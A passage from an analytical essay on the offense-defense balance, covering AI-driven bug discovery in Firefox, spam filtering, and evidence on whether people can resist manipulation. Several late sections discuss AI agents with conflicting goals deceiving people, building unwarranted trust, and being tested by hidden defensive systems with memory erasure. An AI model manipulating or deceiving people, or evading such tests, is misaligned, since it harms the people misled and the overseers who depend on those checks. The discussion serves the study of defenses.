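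The exponent is between 2 and 4 for a simple kind of fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program altered inputs and checks for crashes. Lohn and Jackson's figures for a fuzzer run on the video software FFmpeg fit an exponent of 3 and a *C* of 85.5. Counting from the first week, the fuzzer finds about 36 flaws by the eighteenth day and would never find more than 43.

The program may still have more than 43 flaws, because a fuzzer can exhaust the flaws it is good at finding while a person who reasons about the code continues to find others. So when discoveries stop, the defender may have found all the flaws or may only have reached the limit of one method. Searching with a different method can help show which.

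Lohn and Jackson think better discovery tools could help attackers more than defenders. A faster tool with the same limits finds many flaws early, which helps a defender clean up a program before its release. A more creative tool may keep finding flaws for years after release that defenders must fix and attackers might use. But the power law describes only how many flaws a search finds, and which side benefits depends on who searches first and how fast the defender responds. An exponent below 1 also can't describe a real program forever, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Lohn and Jackson accept this, but saw no sign in 2022 that human searchers were near the limit.

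### The search of Firefox in 2026

Mozilla's Firefox browser had been through decades of fuzzing and security review when the AI company Anthropic searched it for bugs with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in early 2026. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Anthropic found 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla these findings over two weeks and found more than 500 unknown flaws across open-source projects.

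Mozilla then searched the browser with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found 271 more security flaws, which it fixed in the April release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One bug that it described publicly was 20 years old, and fuzzers had missed another for years. One would expect these results if the older methods had stopped finding flaws while some still remained.

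The total number of security fixes rose too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outside researchers had reported 41 of the flaws fixed in April, and Mozilla found the rest itself. Mozilla also wrote that it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden bugs.

It is harder to tell whether discoveries slowed after that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports a further 81 flaws that a rival company's model had found by November. That is fewer than 271, but a different model found them, and the amount of searching may have differed a lot. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in a single October release. Its headline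 credits OpenAI's models with all of them, about twice as many as OpenAI claimed.

Mozilla has also changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that many recent releases contained more security fixes than before. But Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping them, and it has released new versions more often since September, so comparing advisories or releases across the year would be misleading. The figures show that Mozilla is finding and fixing far more flaws, but they do not show that it is running out of flaws to find.

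### Are the defects finite?

Mozilla is more confident than these figures warrant. Its *The zero-days are numbered* attributes offense's past advantage to an attack surface that was finite but too large to defend fully, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe would. Automated tools missed some kinds of flaws that skilled people could find, so an attacker could spend months of expert work on a single one. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and Mythos Preview can't. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

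A defender that can find every kind of flaw can still miss individual flaws. Each of the 81 flaws found later was either one that the April search had missed or one that developers had introduced since, so the defender had not fully covered the surface. The main risk, according to Mozilla, is that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and bugs could grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers add it, which could keep the surface from growing faster than the defense and gives Mozilla a chance to search new code before an attacker does.

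Some defenses also remove whole groups of openings at once. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines each website, by altering certain shared objects in the program. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter the objects, rather than fixing the escapes one at a time, and this also protected Firefox against attacks that nobody had yet attempted. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. The redesign is a good example of control of the digital terrain, which Lohn lists among the defender's advantages in cyber conflict.

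The sandbox also means that one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker needs several that work together. If an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of a usable flaw in each of three layers, the chance of having all three is 12.5 percent. A single local success may achieve very little, so a layered program doesn't fully meet the condition of aggregative success.

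Large searches work well for software partly because a machine can check the result, and there is no such simple test for manipulation. Mozilla's earlier experiments produced too many false alarms to be useful. A plausible but mistaken report takes moments to generate and a long time to refute. The newer system reports a flaw only after producing a test that makes the program fail. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) quotes the engineer Brian Grinstead, who counted fewer than 15 false positives in total. He said that this reliability depends on a clearly defined condition for success.

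### The cost of keeping up

More than 100 people contributed code to the April repairs. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on foreign press, says the Firefox team was spending 27 percent of its engineering effort on security flaws by November, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Google's Chrome had a record 429 fixes in June. The head of Firefox thinks AI is moving fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive warned that the flood of flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

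Other defenders have far fewer resources. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is concerned about the small teams and volunteers who maintain much of the internet's open-source software. Many of them have neither access to the best tools nor time to act on the results. The same technology could therefore bring Firefox close to saturation while leaving a volunteer project in the phase where extra investment helps attackers.

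A repair must also leave the software working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents. In each match, each team had 15 minutes to defend one machine and break into an identical one. The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while the attacking agents gained entry in 28.3 percent. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9 percent when a successful defense also had to keep the service running without interruption, and to 15.2 percent when it also had to prevent every intrusion.

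Under either of these stricter standards, the difference between attack and defense was no longer statistically significant, but 46 team results are too few to show that the two sides were equal. All the matches used the same model and the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how the balance changes with investment. It does show how much the apparent winner depends on what counts as a successful defense.

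### Spam and the reach of a single filter

Spam filtering is closer to defending human judgment, because many spam messages try to deceive the reader. Mail providers do much of the filtering centrally. If a spammer sends the same message to a million accounts at one provider, the provider can use complaints from the first readers to block it for everyone else.

Suppose the filter recognizes a message after 1,000 copies have reached readers and blocks the rest. The campaign then reaches 1,000 people whether the spammer sends 100,000 copies (1 percent of targets) or 10 million (0.01 percent). Sending more copies gains the spammer nothing, whereas launching more missiles at a ship gained the attacker more hits. Central filtering makes this possible because every customer benefits from what a few have noticed, instead of each having to learn to recognize the spam alone.

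The spammer can respond by changing the message. If every new version gets 1,000 copies through before the filter recognizes it, the spammer can deliver more spam by writing more versions. The outcome then depends on how much work it takes to write a new version and how well the filter recognizes variations on an old one. A message written for a single reader is even harder to filter, because there are no earlier complaints to learn from. The provider can't block everything unfamiliar, because that would block legitimate mail too.

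The percentage of spam that filters catch doesn't by itself show whether they are beating spammers. A filter that stops 90 percent of 10 spam messages lets one through, and so does a filter that stops 99 percent of 100. A fair comparison over time would count the spam that reaches people and the legitimate mail that filters wrongly block. Without those counts, spam filtering is better evidence that one defense can work against many attacks at once than that defense has won.

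### Disease

People who apply offense-defense theory to biology usually conclude that biology favors offense. Several readers argued this in comments on Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). One of them, Chris Said, pointed out that a world with hundreds of new engineered viruses might need hundreds of vaccines, because a vaccine that protects a whole population against one virus may do nothing against the next. Said doubted that broad vaccines would ever work well enough to solve this, because of the limits of the immune system.

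Isolation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could protect people against many viruses at once. But Said worried about the side effects of using ultraviolet light everywhere, and isolation has obvious drawbacks. Saturation may therefore require measures that people would refuse to accept. These comments are arguments, not measurements, but they concern the condition most in doubt.

### Does the balance change at all?

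Maxwell Tabarrok thinks predictions of this sort rely too much on intuition. He argues that the balance between offense and defense has been remarkably stable through large changes in technology. Computing has become cheaper by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per person show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.

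He suggests that this is because most attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. A technology that favors attack or defense may therefore make little difference to the balance of power. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that this doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy the world. Dai also suggested that people or AI systems whose values can no longer change could try to manipulate everyone else's values without having to defend their own.

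Tabarrok also argues, on economic grounds, that the more an attack threatens, the more its victims can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any defense that costs less than the losses it prevents. Accurate rifles made it much easier to attack a president from a distance, so presidents got armored cars and bulletproof glass.

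This is a good reason not to predict disaster from an improvement in offense alone. But it only explains why outcomes may stay stable, while the offense-defense balance relates outcomes to investments. If a president is as safe as before only because protection costs ten times as much, the balance has moved toward offense. The extra effort at Firefox could hide a similar change. Even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same, users would go without features that the engineers had no time to build. The argument also assumes that an affordable defense exists and that the defender has time to adopt it. Another commenter on Tabarrok's article noted that if people need a fixed amount of time to respond, faster attacks can favor offense even when both sides' tools improve equally.

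In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe objects more directly to the historical evidence. The balance usually concerns two specific states and a specific territory, while deaths in war are counted across the whole world. A strong offense may cause more wars, but a strong defense may make each war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay level even if the balance shifted a great deal. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is confident that the four strongest groups 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent.

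Territory is a better measure of conquest, but it also reflects population, administration and much else. O'Keefe's stronger point is that a temporary advantage for offense is enough to conquer a society permanently, and the victims gain nothing if defense catches up later. He adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, although the average shows no trend. A reader replied that this may only reflect larger states and alliances fighting at the same time. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the country's population, by the reader's figure, but barely affected the world total.

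So the historical record supports Tabarrok's warning that defenders adapt, but it can't show that the balance seldom changes. Nor can it show where a particular contest will end up as investment grows. The four conditions are more informative about that, and the cases differ mostly in whether the defender can reach saturation:

| Case | Local defense superiority | Defensive saturation | Gap exploitation | Aggregative success | Likely scaling |
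|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground invasion | Holds | Holds once troops fill the front | Holds | Holds | OD-scaling |
| Missile defense | Holds | Probably fails | Holds, because interceptors miss | Holds | Offensive, in total hits |
| Drone swarms | Probably holds | Plausible | Probably holds | Holds if damage adds up | Possibly OD-scaling |
| Software flaws | Holds once users install the repair | Unproven | Holds | Weaker where attackers need several flaws | OD-scaling if discovery outpaces new flaws |
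| Email spam | Holds for messages the filter recognizes | Doubtful while new versions are cheap | Holds for new versions | Holds if a few replies are enough | Uncertain; more copies of one message gain little |
| Engineered disease | Depends on the vaccine or barrier | Doubtful at a bearable cost | Holds for new pathogens | Holds if one outbreak can spread | Usually judged offensive |
| Manipulation | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

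## Whether a defended person can tell manipulation from honest persuasion

Once users patch a software flaw, attacks through that flaw fail and the program otherwise works as before. Local defense superiority would require a manipulative technique to fail just as completely against a prepared person. But a person can't simply reject every message that uses the technique, because honest speakers use it too. An urgent warning about a bank account may come from a fraudster or from the bank. A person's defense is therefore a filter, which can let a manipulative message through (a miss) or turn an honest one away (a false alarm).

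### The price of general suspicion

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that someone receives 1,000 messages and 50 of them are manipulative. She accepts 80 percent of the honest messages and 40 percent of the manipulative ones. Then a warning makes her more suspicious of everything, and her acceptance of both kinds falls by 20 percentage points:

| | Honest messages accepted, out of 950 | Manipulative messages accepted, out of 50 |
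|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 760 | 20 |
| After the warning | 570 | 10 |

Her suspicion leads her to reject 10 manipulative messages and 190 honest ones. This leaves her better off only if one manipulative message does more than 19 times as much harm as one honest message does good. That may be true of a fraud that would empty her savings account, but it is unlikely for most of the news she reads.

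The figure of 19 depends on the mix of messages. If a share *m* of them is manipulative, and suspicion lowers acceptance of both kinds equally, suspicion is worthwhile only when the harm from accepting a manipulative message is more than (1 − *m*)/*m* times the benefit of accepting an honest one. When half of the messages are manipulative, as may be the case with calls from unknown numbers, this factor is 1, so suspicion is much easier to justify.

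Signal detection theory treats a listener's ability to tell manipulative messages from honest ones separately from her suspicion of messages in general. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. Each message gives the listener an impression of how honest it is, and she accepts those above a cutoff. Honest messages seem more honest on average than manipulative ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, which misinformation researchers also call discernment, is the distance between the two groups. Response bias is her general tendency to accept or reject messages of either kind.

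If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the distance is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of honest messages she accepts, *F* is the share of manipulative messages she accepts, and *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. In the illustration, *d*′ is 1.09 both before the warning (0.84 + 0.25) and after it (0.25 + 0.84), so she has become stricter but no better at telling honest messages from manipulative ones.

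Another measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen honest message looks more honest to her than a randomly chosen manipulative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Her AUC is 0.78. The same bell curves can be used to work out the cost of near-total protection. If she raises her cutoff until only 1 percent of manipulative messages get through, she loses this many honest ones:

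| AUC | Share of honest messages rejected | Approximate number out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 89% | 850 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 660 |
| 0.99 | 17% | 160 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 20 |

Even if a defended person could tell manipulation from honest persuasion with an AUC of 0.9, she would have to reject most of what honest people tell her. Local defense superiority therefore requires either that she tell the two apart nearly perfectly or that her defense not depend on her impressions.

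### Checking the truth and judging appearances

A loose, unfinished draft from 2025 sketches four simple models of what happens when AI improves the tools on both sides of a contest. In two of them the attacker looks for holes, and in the other two the attacker forges things:

| What the attacker does | What the defender can do | Who gains from better tools on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Finds holes | Plug them | Defender |
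| Finds holes | Only watch them | Attacker |
| Forges items | Verify their quality | Defender |
| Forges items | Only examine their appearance | Attacker |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model applies again when the defender can plug the holes. When the defender can only watch them, attention limits how many it can guard. If a guard can watch three holes at a time and both sides know of the same four, an attacker who picks one at random finds it unwatched a quarter of the time. If both sides know of the same hundred, that rises to 97 percent.

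People can learn to guard against many of their weaknesses, but they can't remove them the way Mozilla removed a flaw from Firefox. Someone who is lonely, or who tends to obey officials, can learn to be wary when a stranger offers friendship or claims authority, but while she is watching for one approach she may not notice another.

In the forgery models, both sides have the same imperfect tool for telling good items from bad. For example, a merchant might deliver wool to an auction, where the buyer inspects it for quality. The merchant can also use any improvement in the inspection tool, but better tools still help the buyer because the only way to pass a perfect test of quality is to supply good wool.

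But a detector can help the attacker when the defender cares about a fact that the item itself doesn't contain. A teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay has only the text. If a detector picks up signs of machine writing, the student can run the same detector on each draft and revise until the signs are gone. If the detector caught every sign, the revised essay would be indistinguishable from one the student wrote.

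The draft predicts on these grounds that AI will favor offense in targeted phishing and defense in detecting posts that break a platform's rules. These predictions are guesses, and the draft's attempt at a formal model contains a contradiction that its author marked for repair. The models also assume that both sides have equally good tools. A teacher with a private detector that students cannot test against would be in a better position.

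Still, the distinction between verifying and examining is useful for persuasion, because a single message can contain some claims that the recipient can verify and others that she can only examine. If a caller says that the bank has frozen her account, she can hang up and ring the number on her card. The fraud then fails however convincing the caller was, and an honest caller loses only a few minutes. If a man she met online says that he loves her, no one can verify it from his words, and a better test for insincere writing would also help him sound sincere. Other claims fall in between, because she could verify them only with more time or expertise than she has.

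An argument made of true but selected facts is also hard to check, because the listener can confirm every statement and still have to find out what the speaker left out.

### Training people to recognize the signs

Inoculation is training meant to help people filter out manipulation. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to weakened examples of manipulative techniques before they meet the real thing. It mostly teaches them to recognize surface signs such as emotional language, and Stafford notes that opinions differ on whether any such signs reliably identify misinformation.

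In the browser game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes spreading fake news. They practice six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories, and try to gain followers without losing credibility. Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19, covers three techniques in about five minutes. In early trials, people rated news items before and after playing, and the trials usually found that players trusted the false items less afterward. Some of the analyses left out the true items.

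Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five papers to separate discrimination from response bias. They measured bias with the formula

*B*″D = [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) − *HF*] / [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) + *HF*]

where *H* and *F* are now the shares of true and false news items that people accept. The value is −1 for someone who accepts everything and 1 for someone who rejects everything. The woman in the illustration went from −0.45 to 0.45. Four of their comparisons were:

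| Group | Participants | AUC before and after | Suspicion (*B*″D) before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, online players | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, recruited players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, comparison group for the recruited players | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, online players | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

The recruited players clearly became more suspicious, but the change in their AUC was small enough to be due to chance. The rise from 0.88 to 0.91 among online players of Bad News is statistically reliable, but the test had a flaw. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that the true headlines had received so much news coverage that people gave them nearly the top rating before playing. The test's researchers had made up the false headlines.

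A controlled trial of the game Go Viral! also had an ambiguous result. Players' discrimination was no better immediately after the game but had improved a week later, as had that of people who played Tetris instead. The later test used different news items, which may have been easier.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of psychology students, with 353 participants in total. After people played Bad News, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets by 0.51. AUC, a measure of how well they could tell true tweets from false ones, did not change. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, but the combined data showed no such difference.

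Each participant in these replications rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. If acceptance fell by 20 percentage points for both kinds, the average participant would reject 4.8 more false tweets and 1.6 more true ones. General suspicion can therefore look like a good defense in a laboratory even if it would do harm in ordinary life, where most people see more true news than false, as Seabrooke and her co-authors note.

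The strongest result in favor of the game Bad News came from a trial with 1,002 people in India, whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the improvement may have occurred because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant improvement. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, but each set had only two true headlines, so the trial could only roughly measure whether people still trusted true headlines.

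### The reply from supporters of inoculation

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. This directly answers the main criticism, because the analysis applies the critics' own distinction to much more data.

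Stafford became more favorable to inoculation after reading it, but he is still concerned that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes the method. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more experiments like them won't correct it. He also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people were more skeptical after inoculation but no better at telling true information from false.

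Another synthesis, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It combines individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Reminders to think about accuracy affected neither suspicion nor the ability to tell true from false. Only financial incentives improved that ability without making people more suspicious, which suggests that some errors in these tests come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability.

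Practice with feedback may help a little. Seabrooke and her co-authors summarize a 2024 trial with 2,558 online participants. Discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations among those who played Bad News and then did exercises with feedback, but did not improve among those who only played. Suspicion rose in both groups, by 0.16 with the exercises and 0.35 without them. The preprint found no significant benefit from feedback, so it remains unclear whether feedback helps.

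Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves discrimination slightly or not at all, but neither answer would establish local defense superiority. Even if the rise in AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 was real and came entirely from the game, someone who wanted to stop 99 percent of false items would still have to reject about 67 percent of true ones, down from 75 percent, on the bell-curve calculation above. Despite that improvement, manipulation would be far from useless against her unless she stopped believing most of what she reads.

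These trials ask people to rate short news items, so they test manipulation only indirectly and don't measure whether someone would resist a long conversation or a personal appeal. A true headline can also be misleading in Tarsney's sense. But participants mostly had to judge by appearances, while a reader at home can look up a suspicious claim. She may therefore detect manipulation better than the tests suggest when the claim is easy to check, and worse when it isn't.

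### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

A label on AI-written text lets readers know its source, which they could not reliably tell from the wording. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels for some content, and members of the US Congress proposed similar laws in 2023. If readers trust machines less than people, labels might make machine-written propaganda less persuasive without any training for readers.

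Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026). Each participant read one of four messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favor of different policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

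The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Compared with no label, it changed the persuasive effect by 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might still have weakened the messages by up to 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the average effect. Compared with the human label, the difference was −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). Older participants, however, responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

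This is fairly strong evidence about labels, at least for the kind of message in the study. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so there was plenty of persuasion for a label to reduce. But the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the label described the model as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for messages that imitate a personal, human voice. Their data are from July 2024, and attitudes toward AI may have changed since.

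The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can resist manipulation. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a reader who changed her mind may have been responding sensibly to a good argument. Rejecting a good argument because a machine wrote it would have been a false alarm. A label that discloses who wrote a message doesn't show whether the message is misleading, so readers can't rely on it to filter out manipulation. A manipulator can also leave the label off.

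### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have a capacity for "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental checks against being misinformed. Their argument is evolutionary. If listening did people more harm than good, they would stop, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Communication therefore lasts only if people can sort good information from bad. They check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

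Mercier has since argued that people more often err by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. A claim that conflicts with someone's beliefs tends to fail unless a trusted source or a good argument supports it. People can accept a surprising truth from someone they don't trust if they can follow the argument for it, because they can then partly verify the argument themselves.

The inoculation data give this view some support. In the trials that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, participants had average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.89 before any training, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had so little effect partly because people were already reasonably good at the task. If vigilance works as Mercier says, people already reject honest messages more often than they accept false ones, and a campaign that only makes them more suspicious could add to those rejections.

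But the evolutionary argument concerns averages, and listening can be worthwhile overall even if a few speakers do serious harm, just as people keep using email despite fraud. Human vigilance also developed in small groups, where a liar risked a bad reputation and had to meet the listener again. Someone using an anonymous, easily replaced account faces neither problem. Vigilance is a good reason to doubt that people believe whatever they hear, but it doesn't establish local defense superiority, which is a much stronger claim.

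### Software that supplies the missing context

If people can't judge well enough by appearances, someone else might do part of the checking for them. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AIs that look for misleading statements and add notes with relevant information. Such a system might add that a politician's tax rise applies to everyone. Such notes bring the reader closer to semi-ideal conditions and leave the decision to her. In the four models' terms, they turn some claims that she could only examine into claims that someone has verified.

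Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that lead readers toward the conclusions people reach after long investigation. This would require expensive human research, but only about once per generation of AI. Tarsney adds that a defensive system must be factually reliable, and that readers need assurance that its training was politically neutral.

Tarsney would also require the publisher of a machine-written text to disclose which model produced it, the instructions the model received and the full original output, rather than just label the text as machine-written. A reader, or her defensive system, could then see whether someone had asked for a misleading message or quoted an accurate one selectively. He accepts that this would be hard to enforce if anyone can run a powerful model privately.

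Defense is harder when the manipulator is more capable than the defensive system. Tarsney considers a manipulator that is an AI agent, a system that pursues goals over time, and whose goals conflict with ours. The defensive system would only do the task it is given, as a simple language model does. It would not be an agent, so it would have no long-term goal to serve by misleading people. Tarsney thinks it could still protect people against the more capable agent because its job is easier.

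He gives two reasons. First, leading someone toward what she would believe on informed reflection works with her own tendencies, so giving her the information and time to think may be enough. Leading her away takes more planning and may fail if she comes across a fact that undermines what she is being led to believe. Second, misleading people usually requires some falsehoods, and a liar has to keep each new statement consistent with all the earlier ones, while true statements are automatically consistent with each other.

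As evidence, Tarsney notes that people earn far more by selling real goods than through outright scams, and that scientists usually do better by making discoveries than by faking them. Great intelligence doesn't make someone irresistible either, as Einstein's failure to persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons shows.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Honest trade also benefits from courts, refunds and repeat customers, so its success doesn't show how well honest persuasion would work without them. Einstein's failure shows that a brilliant person may fail to persuade people of something he believes is right, but it doesn't test honest persuasion against deception. The argument about consistency doesn't apply to a manipulator who misleads by choosing which true facts to present.

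The argument about information and time is more convincing, but it depends on the listener having both. A fraudster who insists on payment within the hour leaves the listener no time to find out the truth. A delay on large transfers may then protect her better than a note. Tarsney also describes how a capable AI system could build unwarranted trust or discourage the right questions, and she might then ignore a correct note.

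He does not claim that the advantage is absolute. A dangerous agent may need to deceive people only once or twice, so he would also have defensive systems test agents before release. The defensive systems would have no natural advantage in these tests, because spotting a tendency to mislead is a different task from correcting a misleading statement. Developers could give them an artificial advantage by letting them see inside the agent while telling the agent as little as possible about them. Developers could also run thousands of simulated conversations, some with a seemingly naive official, and erase the agent's memory after each one.

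Annotation would work best against techniques that rely on a specific, checkable claim, such as a false account balance or an invented quotation. If a correct note reaches the defended person before she acts, and she believes it, the technique may fail almost every time with few false alarms, as local defense superiority requires. A manipulator who has spent months becoming her closest friend may never need to make a checkable claim.

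## Whether every opening for manipulation can be covered

A person who is ready for one manipulative technique may still fall for another. Whether defenders can reach saturation depends on how many openings there are and how many resources it takes to cover them and keep them covered.

### What counts as an opening

In persuasion, an attack vector combines a person, a decision, a channel, a moment and a technique. For example, a fraudster might call a finance clerk on a Friday afternoon, claim to be her chief executive and press her to pay an invoice before the weekend. She might refuse the same request if it came by email or on a quiet Tuesday.

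A firm with 1,000 employees, 5 decisions worth attacking, 4 channels and 6 techniques has 120,000 possible combinations on any one day, and 30 million over 250 working days. An attacker can also use several of these combinations in a row. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) describes an attack on a senior researcher that starts with an email from a supposed colleague and exploits people's tendency to trust information that several sources confirm.

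A single defense can cover many of these combinations. A clerk who learns to recognize false urgency may notice it on the telephone and in email. A spam filter covers one channel for everyone, and a rule that two people must approve each large payment covers that decision whenever it is made. So the number of openings that matter depends on how much each defense covers.

### The case for a short list

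Manipulators reuse a small number of techniques, and the game Bad News teaches six of the common ones. Phishing emails also reuse a few stories. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied ten simulated phishing emails that a hospital system sent to its staff. Each used one of five stories: an account problem, a shared document, a change in benefits, a new workplace rule, or a traffic or parking violation.

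People can also apply what they learn about a technique to new examples. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) showed people a video about manipulative emotional language. The viewers became better at telling manipulative social media posts from neutral ones, even though the test posts were written and did not appear in the video.

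The list of important decisions may be even shorter. A fraudster cares whether someone sends money, reveals a password or installs a program, but has no use for most of that person's other decisions.

A short list helps only if defenders can recognize what is on it. *Proactive Defense* (2025) reports how well AI models detect named persuasion techniques, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most instances and raises few false alarms. GPT-4 scored above 0.90 for appeals to fear, while open-source models scored below 0.30 for equivocation, which misleads through ambiguous wording. These scores are for different models as well as different techniques. Still, someone who relied on one of those open-source models would have little protection against equivocation, even though it is on the list.

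### The case that the list never ends

Click rates also varied widely between two hospital emails that both announced changes in employee benefits. About 7.6 percent of recipients clicked the link in the email about open enrollment, and 30.8 percent clicked the one about vacation policy. Fake benefits notices are therefore more like a group of software flaws than a single flaw, and some are much easier to exploit than others.

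In the first month, 9.7 percent of employees clicked a phishing link. After eight months, 56 percent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth. The average click rate was about 12.7 percent per email. If every employee had been that likely to click each time, 61 to 66 percent would have clicked at least once in seven or eight emails. The actual figure is only a little lower, so the clicks did not all come from a small group of careless people.

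Some people, however, are consistently easier to fool than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing simulations with 19,341 employees at a large research university. Those who had clicked on one email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects stable differences between people. The click and the training page that followed it together raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Defenders could give extra protection to the people most at risk, but they can't ignore the others, who still clicked 9 percent of the time.

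The openings also change over time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that in computer systems, suppliers change their code, new employees join, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. People's circumstances change at least as often. Someone who normally ignores delivery notices may click on one while waiting for a parcel, and someone who has just lost a job may listen to an offer they would have laughed at a month earlier.

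A language model can also write a new message for every target. A new message is a new opening only if it gets past the existing defenses. The hospital results suggest that changes of wording or circumstance often do this when people have to judge messages by appearance. Defenders can make a short list of techniques, but they can't fully cover the items on it, and a list of only the openings they could close completely may have no end.

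### Whether a fix exists and what it costs to spread

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can use it. It also depends on the defense, because publication can do little for defenders unless an effective fix exists and they have the resources to spread it.

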